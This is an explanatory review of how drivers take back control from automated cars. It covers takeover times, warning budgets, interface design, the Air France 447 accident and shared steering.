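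### Does traffic slow drivers down?

Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that other traffic lengthened it, which could be because drivers have more to check. Sekadakis and Yannis found the opposite in a later review of 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3. In their analysis, takeover time was about 11% shorter with each step up from free-flowing to heavy traffic. They suggest that drivers are more attentive in heavy traffic. NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, has summarised the review.

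The two reviews measured slightly different things. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether drivers had to consider another road user, such as a car in the lane they wanted to enter, when choosing what to do. Sekadakis and Yannis looked at traffic volume. Both effects could be real, because a busy road might keep a driver alert before the takeover request, while a car alongside gives the driver another decision to make after it.

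The difference could also come from comparing unlike experiments. In the following invented example, heavier traffic adds 0.4 seconds in both studies, but drivers in one have much more time to respond.

| Study | Free-flowing | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second budget | 4.0 s | 4.4 s | Not tested |
| 7-second budget | Not tested | 2.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Average | 4.0 s | 3.4 s | 2.8 s |

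When the two studies are pooled, the average time drivers take to resume control falls by 0.6 seconds with each step up in traffic, even though traffic slows drivers within each study. An analyst can adjust for the time budget if the studies report it, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

Results from a single experiment avoid this problem, and they support the earlier review. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. Older drivers' times rose by a similar amount. This suggests that heavier traffic delays takeovers when the driver has to find a gap in the next lane, as at the roadworks. It is weaker evidence for a delay when the driver only has to stay in lane.

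The Athens review also associated urgent takeover requests with 37% longer takeover times, which seems to contradict the earlier finding on urgency. The reason may be that "urgent" there describes how the alert looks or sounds, not how close the hazard is. The two reviews agree that takeover times are longer when the time budget is longer. Sekadakis and Yannis found that each extra second in the budget went with a 1.8% longer takeover time.

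### Simulators and test drivers

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. Other evidence comes from California, where companies testing automated cars on public roads have to report disengagements, when the system switches off or the driver takes over. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed reports from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, this analysis covered 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The average across all the takeovers was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

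The people in these cars were very different from most simulator participants. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), which looked at an earlier set of the reports, describes test drivers who were rigorously trained, constantly alert and told to take control as often as they felt necessary. After the car alerted them to a failure, Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to resume control and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84.

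The two companies' averages were almost identical, even though Mercedes-Benz reported about one disengagement per mile and Google about one per 900 miles. Frequent failures therefore do not explain why both groups were so fast, and the drivers' constant alertness is a more likely reason. The simulator drivers who braked for a stop sign were about as quick, at 0.87 seconds, so such short times are not limited to real roads.

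A company also cannot assume that its test drivers will stay alert, as the Tempe crash showed. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, and suggested that drivers had come to trust the technology more. Researchers now have less of this evidence. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), California required companies to state drivers' reaction times only in early versions of its annual reports.

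### Ordinary drivers on real roads

A fairer comparison would test similar people in a simulator and a real car. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, came closer by testing 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 others in a Tesla on British motorways. Both groups received requests in the same format and could wait until they felt it was safe to respond.

| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
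|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Shortest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took over faster on the motorway than in the simulator, possibly because the danger was real. The motorway drivers had also completed extra driver training and had used driver assistance before, unlike the simulator group. They could take over with the wheel, the brake or a stalk, while simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen in the middle of the car. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

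Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators show the direction and relative size of effects well, but not exact times. They base this on a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road. However, they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and any two sorted lists rise together. The correlation shows that the times were spread out similarly, with a few very slow responses in both settings. It does not show that a handheld phone, for example, would cause the same delay on a motorway as in a simulator.

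*Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 people who each received four requests to take back control on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving. All of them switched the system off within ten seconds. After 72% of the requests, drivers looked at the instrument panel before they took hold of the wheel, put a foot on the accelerator and switched off the automation. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with practice.

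Another road study did find that drivers took over faster as they gained experience, which matches the simulator evidence. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) observed 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco while a hidden person simulated the automated driving. Neither road study staged an emergency, so they reveal little about how fast drivers can respond when they have to.

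### Sleepy drivers and long drives

Experiments seldom test the drivers who are likely to be slowest. People who had their eyes closed before a request to take over took 1.19 seconds longer than alert people with no side task, but this result comes from five studies at most, and closing one's eyes on instruction is not the same as falling asleep. Too few studies reported drowsiness or the length of the automated drive for Zhang and colleagues to include either in their models.

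Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from hard mental work or long, monotonous monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Researchers who measure only the length of a drive cannot tell which of the two slowed the driver's response.

Some simulator studies found slower responses after longer periods of automation, and at least one found no effect. In the test-track experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues compared 4.5 minutes of automation with 14 minutes. After both durations, all 17 drivers switched the system off well before they reached simulated roadworks, and only one takeover exceeded the six seconds the car allowed. But 14 minutes is short for a motorway trip, and the drivers had a game to play, which may have kept them awake.

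*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that participants also know they are in an experiment, so they may expect something to happen. The paper also notes that individual drivers can take much longer than average.

Even alert drivers can take much longer than average to resume control. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers in heavy traffic took an average of 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so researchers often describe them with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If these drivers' times followed that distribution, about one in 100 would exceed 7.1 seconds and one in 1,000 would exceed 9.1 seconds. The distribution may not apply to a driver who has fallen asleep.

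## How much warning is enough

A car's time budget has to allow for slow drivers and for the manoeuvre that follows the driver's first input. If the budget equalled the average takeover time, many drivers would reach the hazard before touching the wheel, and most of the others would have too little time left to avoid it.

### Planning for slow drivers

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, tested 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. The drivers were reading aloud from a tablet when the car asked them to take over, and each did this in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Their takeover times averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, these two figures are enough to estimate how long the slowest responses took. For a mean m and a standard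 deviation s:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = 0.220, so σ = 0.469

median = m/√(1 + s²/m²) = 3.2 s

95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ) = 7.0 s

99th percentile = median × e^(2.326σ) = 9.6 s

| Point in the distribution | Takeover time | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 s | 115 m |
| Mean | 3.6 s | 130 m |
| 95th percentile | 7.0 s | 250 m |
| 99th percentile | 9.6 s | 345 m |

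With ten seconds' warning at the roadworks, 0.8% of takeovers would come too late even for a first touch of the brake. The driver also needs time for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) in which four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within a preset limit. If the driver at the roadworks also needs four seconds, the first input has to come within six, and about 9% of takeovers would come too late.

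These percentiles are only an illustration. The drivers were travelling at 30 or 60 mph and had 20 seconds to respond, so some may have responded slowly because they had no need to hurry. The sample also mixes four kinds of weather, which matters more than one would guess from the averages.

| Weather | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated 99th percentile | Estimated share over ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
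| Clear | 3.09 s | 0.89 s | 5.7 s | Almost none |
| All four combined | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 9.6 s | 0.8% |
| Fog | 4.24 s | 2.52 s | 13.1 s | 3.3% |

The mean takeover time is little more than a second longer in fog than in clear weather, but the estimated 99th percentile is more than twice as long. A warning time set by adding a fixed margin to the mean could therefore be long enough for almost every driver in clear weather but too short for one driver in 30 in fog. The University of Southampton researchers likewise advise designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average.

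### What makes a takeover good

Li and colleagues used several common measures of takeover quality:

- Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. They calculated it at the moment the car had fully changed lane, and called anything under 1.5 seconds a critical encounter.
- Combined acceleration is √(a² + b²), where a is the strongest acceleration or braking and b the strongest sideways acceleration. Tyres lose their grip at about 11 m/s².
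- Steering steadiness is the standard deviation of the steering wheel's angle, so a higher figure means rougher steering.

Other researchers measure lane position, which shows whether the driver is drifting. Crashes are the most direct measure, but a small experiment may not produce enough of them to compare two designs.

All three measures were worse in fog than in clear weather. Average time to collision fell from 9.4 to 2.8 seconds, combined acceleration rose from 2.7 to 4.0 m/s², and the steering figure rose from 7.3 to 11.4 degrees. These averages include a second group of 39 drivers, aged 60 to 81. The older drivers' takeover times did not reflect the added danger of fog. They took over about as quickly in fog (4.36 seconds) as in clear weather (4.46 seconds), but had 26 collisions or critical encounters in fog, compared with one in clear weather and rain combined.

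The likely reason is that the drivers could not see the obstacle, a stationary car, in fog that limited visibility to about 100 metres. At 60 mph a car covers that distance in 3.7 seconds, so for most of the 20-second budget the drivers had control but could not see the hazard. The request had told them only to take over. A budget counted from the request can therefore overstate the time a driver can use.

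Drivers' opinions are another measure. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) asked drivers whether they had enough time, how likely an accident seemed, and how satisfied they were with their performance. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover went and recommend combining several.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested two lengths of warning on BMW employees in a simulator. Each car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h for about 14 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a screen. Then the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal an accident in the lane, and the system issued a takeover request. Drivers could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty. A second group drove the same route manually and received no warning sound.

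| Group | Drivers analysed | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 6.8 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 5.7 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 seconds | 5 | 2.9 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 seconds | 8 | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the longer time budget took longer to respond. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds with the five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with the seven-second one. They used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before responding, which left about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

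The extra time improved some decisions. More drivers steered round the accident and fewer braked, which Gold and colleagues consider a good sign because drivers tend to brake when they need more time to decide. With five seconds, three drivers made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a crash. Peak acceleration was lower with seven seconds, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

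Manual drivers with five seconds responded after 1.23 seconds, excluding one who moved before the accident was visible, and so had about 3.8 seconds left for the manoeuvre. Drivers taking over from automation with seven seconds had slightly longer, about 4.1 seconds, yet their peak acceleration was twice as high. Gold and colleagues conclude that two more seconds could not fully make up for having been out of the loop. The manual group was tiny, but the difference between automated and manual driving was statistically significant at both five and seven seconds.

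Drivers take over less safely when they have less warning. Mok and colleagues (2015) had drivers watch a video, then gave them two, five or eight seconds to take over before a road hazard. According to a summary by iMotions, a research software company, few drivers coped safely with two seconds, while most did with five or eight.

### Understanding takes longer than acting

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know what is behind the car. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017) tracked the eyes, hands and feet of 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some were playing Tetris on a tablet when the takeover request came. The table shows how long it took 90% of these highly distracted drivers to perform each action.

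| Action | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Look at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Many of the drivers were probably driving by hand for several seconds before they first checked their speed or the traffic behind. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites similar evidence that drivers need more time after taking control to notice everything relevant around them.

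Kuehn and colleagues recommend giving drivers more than eight seconds of warning so that at least 90% react correctly. But eight seconds is roughly how long it took 90% of drivers to switch the system off, which is a poor guide to when they understood the traffic. For some drivers even ten seconds was too short, and the simulated car had to stop itself.

The late glances do not prove that the driving was unsafe. Manual drivers also took time to check their mirrors and speed, so the delay due to automation was at most about five seconds. Drivers taking over from automation braked for a critical event as promptly as manual drivers and kept at least as much distance from the vehicle ahead. The most distracted drove somewhat more slowly, and may have done so to compensate for what they did not yet know about the situation.

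Awareness also seems to affect some responses more than others. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner, but their takeover time depended more on their spare mental capacity. A quick first reaction is therefore weak evidence that a driver is ready to decide what to do.

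It is harder to tell from these experiments how long the steering takes to settle. Li and colleagues, for example, measured how much drivers moved the wheel but not when their corrections died down.

### When the request comes too early

Liang and colleagues argue that issuing takeover requests earlier and earlier would eventually make outcomes worse, even if short time budgets cause bad takeovers. They describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, peak, and then slowly decline.

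The decline has two causes. A very early request wastes time the driver could have spent on something else, and the driver may also take it for a false alarm. At 130 km/h, a request issued 60 seconds before the roadworks reaches the driver more than two kilometres from them, so the driver may look up, see a clear road and go back to reading. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts (2022) for this danger.

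The rising side of the curve has better support than the falling side. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments that led to suggested budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the suggestion was the longest budget tested or longer, so those experiments could not have found a peak. Huang and Pitts themselves tested only four and seven seconds, so their results are weak evidence about requests that come a minute early. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered ten acceptable for both safety and efficiency. But the older people Yin and Pan (2020) asked preferred 45 seconds to 15.

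The position of the peak also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Liang and colleagues expect safety to level off once drivers have enough time, and attribute most of the later decline to inefficiency and a worse experience. A researcher who did not count convenience might find a plateau, unless drivers began to ignore requests. Liang and colleagues have not yet fitted the curve to data. They propose simulator experiments with time budgets from far too short to far too long, scored on both safety measures and drivers' ratings. They also suggest looking for a range of budgets that is acceptable for most drivers, instead of a single best value.

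### A budget that adapts to the driver

No fixed time budget suits both a driver who is watching the road and one who is playing Tetris. Liang and colleagues therefore want the car to set the budget each time by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the experiments they reviewed, the suggested budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget was for what happens after the driver's first input.

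Suppose the car predicts that a driver watching the road will take two seconds to take over and a driver using a phone will take four. With a six-second buffer, it would issue the request 8 seconds (288 metres) before the roadworks for the first driver and 10 seconds (360 metres) before them for the second. The buffer also has to cover errors in the prediction. If the driver using the phone takes seven seconds, only three remain for the manoeuvre.

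To make the prediction, the car would need information about the road, the system and the driver. Liang and colleagues rate how well research supports each kind.

| What the car needs to know | Where it could get it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| How complex the traffic and road are | Radar, lidar, GPS | Wide |
| What the automated system is doing and its limits | The system's own logs | Wide |
| Whether the driver is physically ready | Steering and pedal sensors | Wide |
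| The driver's age, habits and experience | Questionnaires, past records | Moderate |
| Where the driver is looking | Cameras in the cabin | Emerging |
| The driver's mental state | Wearable devices, such as heart-rate trackers | Emerging |

The review is inconsistent about cameras. Its text describes signals of visual attention as well validated and ready for use, but its table rates them as emerging and notes that poor lighting and obstructions can affect them. Steering sensors are more dependable, but they detect only that a driver's hands are off the wheel, not whether those hands are holding a laptop. Measures of mental state could reveal that a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else, though movement easily disturbs these measures.

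Even with a good prediction, the car may not have enough time to give the driver the warning they need. A slow driver may need a longer buffer as well as a longer takeover time. If the two add up to 12 seconds in the roadworks example, the car should issue the request 432 metres before the closure, but it detects the closure only 360 metres away. To provide 12 seconds, it would have to slow to an average of 108 km/h over those 360 metres. The car can set any time budget for a planned event such as a motorway exit, but for an unplanned one, its sensor range limits the budget unless it brakes.

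### Air France 447

Some failures allow no advance request for a person to take over. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the autopilot switched off without notice and left two co-pilots flying an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier.

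Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up |
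| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft stalled and falling |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The takeover was fast by the usual measure, but its quality was very poor. The pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop to correct the roll, and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the disconnection, it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. The investigators regard surprise as a normal reaction for any crew, and think it partly explains the first excessive movements. They found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling the nose up.

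The displays did not make the cause clear. No message indicated that the speed readings disagreed, and one warned of a maximum speed but not a minimum, which may have led the pilot to fear flying too fast. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. When the guidance bars reappeared on the display, they showed a nose-up command because they had returned in a climb mode, and neither pilot called out the mode change.

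The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected the readings it depended on. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning restarted, just as he was doing something that could help. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and the crew never recognised the stall.

In a car, the first danger after a takeover request is usually the obstacle ahead, but here the crew's own inputs turned a temporary loss of speed readings into a stall. They had 46 seconds before the continuous warning began, more than four times as long as the roadworks driver had, but did not identify the fault or apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed in that time. In earlier incidents that BEA examined, crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either.

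Advance notice might have reduced the surprise or brought the captain back sooner, but BEA also points to weak teamwork and to the co-pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. More broadly, it criticizes the safety model behind the design, which assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On this flight, the crew's failure to steady the aircraft made it impossible for them to diagnose the fault.

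## Designing the handover

The Air France 447 crew had plenty of displays and alarms, but none that identified the fault. Besides improving the warning itself, designers can decide, long before any takeover request, how many modes the system has and what rules govern moving between them.

### Before the request

A driver has less to learn if the same action always has the same effect. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared the Level 2 systems of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. In all four, pressing the accelerator overrides the system until the driver releases the pedal, while braking switches it off until the driver turns it back on. Steering within the lane, however, leaves lane centring on in Ford's and Nissan's systems but switches it off in Tesla's and GM's. GM's can turn back on by itself once the driver has re-centred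 the car.

A carmaker could also offer fewer modes, but if a car with Level 3 had no Level 2, the driver would have to steer by hand wherever Level 3 did not work.

A continuous display can show how close the system is to its limits as well as which mode is on. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested one in a simulated Level 2 car with 40 drivers, who each had three sessions over three weeks. As the car approached a sharp bend, fog or another condition the system could not handle, a cloud on the instrument panel turned yellow and then red, and a message told the driver what to do. When the system stopped steering, the driver heard two falling notes and felt the wheel vibrate. Three notes meant the driver had to control the speed too. A comparison group saw only a basic display of the mode.

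Drivers with the fuller display understood better that the system could not manage every bend (6.2 against 4.3 on a ten-point scale), and their trust grew more between the first and last sessions. They also rated the work as more demanding (21.6 against 16.2 out of 60). But they drove better only in fog, where, according to the paper's table, they strayed about 0.3 metres from the middle of the lane, compared with 0.43 for the other group. In fog they knew no more about the system's limits than the other group did, so knowledge does not explain the better driving. Drivers received the sounds, vibration and cloud together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

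At Level 3 the driver may not be looking at the display. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) reviews 25 simulator experiments on takeover interfaces. In one, people playing a game glanced up after about eight in ten messages about nearby vehicles, but only two in ten about what their own car was doing. Neither kind of message made them take over faster. In another, researchers interrupted a film every 30 seconds to show the road ahead. Viewers took over sooner and knew more about the traffic, perhaps simply because the interruptions broke their concentration, but few people would choose to watch a film this way.

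Drivers might also mistake background information for a takeover request. To avoid this, *Buzz Buzz* (2026) used vibration alone for its road-condition cues, because takeover requests usually engage several senses.

### What a camera can and cannot see

Cameras can detect when a driver looks away or closes their eyes. According to *Driver-Net* (2025), European Union rules require drowsiness warnings in new vehicles made from July 2024, and distraction warnings from July 2026.

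But a camera does not show what the driver is thinking about. *When Context Dominates* (2026) warns that a driver under a high mental load can still appear to drive adequately, so a system that monitors only behaviour would miss the load. A camera also cannot show whether a driver who is watching the road believes the car is at Level 2 or Level 3.

Even distraction that a camera detects can be a poor guide to how a driver will respond. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) had 91 students use a driving simulator for just under three minutes each while doing a memory task on a laptop. For two groups of 13, the car drove itself at Level 2 but failed to detect a fallen tree and, a minute later, a stalled motorcycle. Students with their hands off the wheel did nothing about 46% of these obstacles, compared with 15% for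 those who had to keep a hand on the wheel.

The two groups looked away from the road for almost the same share of the time (76% and 74%), so tracking their gaze with a camera would have shown them to be about equally distracted. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel may remind people that steering is their job. The whole difference in misses came from the first obstacle, which ten of the hands-off students and two of the others missed. Only two students in each group missed the second, probably because the first had put everyone on guard. Hazards are rare on real roads, so most failures there would be more like those at the first obstacle.

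### The content of the request

A takeover request should combine a sound or vibration with a visual message. People absorbed in a side task respond slowly to a purely visual request, and in two of the experiments Kim reviewed they were also worse at staying in their lane afterwards. But people can't tell from a chime alone why they have to take over or what to do.

| Addition to the request | Result |
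|---|---|
| Spoken reason, such as an unclear lane ahead | Hands back on the wheel sooner, but eyes on the road no sooner |
| Symbol of hands holding a wheel | Slower takeover (4.88 s against 4.32 s) |
| More urgent words and vibration | Faster takeover, but less steady steering, and some drivers failed to take over |
| Message to check for hazards | No faster, but more mirror checks |
| Seat vibration showing where another vehicle is approaching from | Faster lane changes and more mirror checks |

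The most helpful additions gave drivers information that the chime did not. The hands symbol only repeated the request, and drivers still had to process it.

Useful information in an alert can also slow a person's first reaction but improve what they do next. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) found that drivers reacted fastest but manoeuvred most abruptly when a simple visual alert was combined with vibration. When the same two channels carried information about the situation, drivers reacted later but manoeuvred most gently. The channel must suit the content. Drivers took much longer to take over when instructions came through vibration alone, probably because the patterns were unfamiliar and there was no picture to help explain them.

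Whether a display marks the danger or a safe path also affects how drivers respond. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that Kim describes, the windscreen display marked either the dangerous part of the road in red or a safe path in green. A quarter of the drivers who saw red braked without changing lane, and none of those who changed lane checked it first. The drivers who saw green all steered round the obstacle along much the same path. This is a good result only if the green path is safe. If the car is handing over because a sensor has failed, the display may mark an occupied lane in green, and drivers who follow it as closely as these did could hit someone.

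### Giving notice in stages

When a handover can be predicted well in advance, the car can prepare the driver in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage design for a motorway exit with 32 people in a simulator: information, a warning and a command. The first stage could give the distance to the exit, so that a driver who looks up and sees a clear road does not mistake the notice for a false alarm.

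Stages can also respond to the driver's attention. In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski used a simulator to compare two systems that do this. One flashed a yellow light after seven seconds of inattention and a red light with vibration five seconds later. After another five seconds it added a tone, and the driver had to take over. The other described each upcoming situation on a head-up display and explained how the car would handle it. If the driver was not watching the road enough, it added a chime, a spoken description and vibration.

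| | Gaze alerts only | Alerts describing the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of situations in advance, as rated by drivers (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Looking at the road in the seconds before a takeover | 58% | 77% |
| Looking away from the road during automation | 52% | 60% |

The descriptions seem to have drawn drivers' eyes to the road when it mattered, but led them to look away more the rest of the time. Only seven people took part, however, and the tests of awareness treated their nearly 70 answers as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The second system was also more lenient, requiring only three unbroken seconds of looking at the road in every 30. A Level 2 driver could satisfy that rule and still look away for more than 20 seconds at a time.

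Explanations take time that a driver may not have. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes a takeover request for drone operators that consists of a beep, about 1.5 seconds of silence and then a spoken reason, while matching icons light up. The most important information comes first, and the time allowed for taking over starts only when the message ends, so that the operator does not have to listen and decide at the same time. If the spoken part lasted three seconds, the message would take up almost half of the ten seconds available at the roadworks. The paper also includes shorter messages made of fragments. A car could use a full sentence for a motorway exit and a few words, such as "Lane closed, move left", for roadworks it has only just detected.

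### Confirming who has control

Pilots usually transfer control aloud. The pilot giving up the controls says "you have control," and the other replies "I have control." Many pilots add a third step, in which the first pilot repeats "you have control." The exchange can still break down under stress. On Air France 447, one co-pilot took control during the stall, and the other took it back almost at once without saying so.

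A car could follow the same principle by requiring one distinct action from the driver and then confirming the result. The confirmation should cover steering and speed separately, because drivers disagree about which functions stay on after they intervene. A message such as "You are steering and controlling the speed" would have helped the drivers in Gothenburg who expected the car to drop from Level 3 to Level 2. The comparison with pilots doesn't show that this would work in cars, because pilots practise the exchange and have a colleague who can challenge a mistake.

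The action for taking over must be easy to do on purpose but hard to do by accident. A long press on two buttons prevents accidental takeovers, but only about a third of the people in the earlier survey said they would press a button to take over. Pushing the wheel or the brake comes more naturally, but is also easier to do by accident.

A system that resists too much can keep a driver from regaining control in time, as Cabrall and colleagues showed. In other groups, the student drove and the car took over if they looked away for too long. In some versions, it took over only if it was also about to leave the road or hit something. To get control back from the simplest version, students were supposed to look at the road for two seconds, but a timing fault made it four. The motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead at full speed, so a student who looked up only then would have reached it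 before the car gave control back.

Students in the backup groups hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while those who drove without automation hit none of 24. In 19 of the collisions, the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not take back control from the car. Another 18 came from other technical faults, so the figures do not show how well a working version of the system would perform. The 19 failed takeovers show why a firm, deliberate input should always override the machine.

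### Sharing the steering

Control can also pass gradually. Under cooperative steering, which Ford and Nissan used, a driver can make a correction within the lane without ending the assistance. In the simulator used for *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), by contrast, pressing the brake gave the driver control of both speed and steering at once, so a driver who braked by reflex would suddenly have to steer as well.

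Mueller and colleagues' survey of drivers' intentions, mentioned earlier and published by the insurer-funded IIHS, covered 1,260 owners of the four makes. The owners watched three videos filmed from a car like their own with the system on. The table compares owners of cooperative systems with the other owners, after adjusting for how they said they would drive without assistance or how often they usually drove hands-free.

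| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would have no hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | No clear difference |
| Passing a truck and trailer close to the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing the same truck after its trailer has swerved | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

This suggests that cooperative steering keeps drivers more willing to act when there is something to act on.

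Most owners in every group, including Tesla's and GM's, also believed that their system stayed on while they steered. This belief is harmless in a Ford, but a Tesla driver who moves over to give a truck room and then relaxes their grip may find that nothing is steering. Owners of both kinds of system described them in much the same way, so if the design does affect behaviour, it must do so through how the car feels to drive.

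Some designers avoid cooperative steering because they fear a different confusion, in which the wheel moves when the driver believes the assistance is off. The survey offers little support for that choice, since switching the assistance off did not make owners aware that it was off. In cooperative systems, however, the motor can resist so strongly that the driver seems to be fighting it. Some carmakers make the wheel resist firmly at first and then give way quickly as the driver keeps turning. This smooths the transfer, especially for a driver whose hands were off the wheel, but Mueller and colleagues say it is unclear how much resistance would make a system feel cooperative.

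### After the driver takes over

Drivers often start steering several seconds before they have checked the mirrors or their speed. The car can help by continuing part of the task. In the roadworks example, the driver first turned the wheel after four seconds, with 216 metres and six seconds left, but needed seven seconds to slow down and merge. Suppose the car goes on braking gently, at 2 m/s², after the driver has begun to steer. The time t to cover the remaining distance then follows from:

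36t − t² = 216, so t ≈ 7.6 s

The driver now has enough time, and the car has slowed to about 75 km/h by the end. But slowing down makes it harder to merge into fast traffic and could surprise the driver behind. The driver taking over also has to know that the car is still braking, or they may brake harder than they need to and then be surprised when the assistance ends. A limited period of support, with a clear signal at the end, would reduce that risk.

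The car can also keep guiding drivers after they have taken over completely. Kim describes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which drivers had 12 seconds to change lane or brake behind a slow vehicle. Arrows or a coloured path on the windscreen helped drivers finish the manoeuvre sooner, but did not make them react sooner. Such displays seem to work best when drivers have time to read them.

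The car should record who was in control. A useful record would include the mode, the time and content of any request, what the display showed, and the input that ended the automation. The record can settle basic facts after a crash. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, recalls the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, in which the car's data showed that Autopilot was on, the car had given no collision warning, and the driver had not tried to intervene. The data could not show what the driver believed the car would do. Engineers can also use such records to find situations in which drivers often take over, or press a control and then quickly undo it.

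### Training and preconceptions

Good signals may not be enough if drivers arrive with the wrong idea of the system. Novakazi compared four studies of drivers: an international survey, a study of everyday driving and two road experiments with simulated automation. She identified six influences on how people understand a system. Drivers encounter two of them, the car's behaviour and its signals, during the trip. The other four are preconceptions, previous experience, trust and how safe the system seems, which drivers bring to the car. The Gothenburg driver who had read that the Level 3 system worked well in cities, for example, was using a prototype that existed only for the study.

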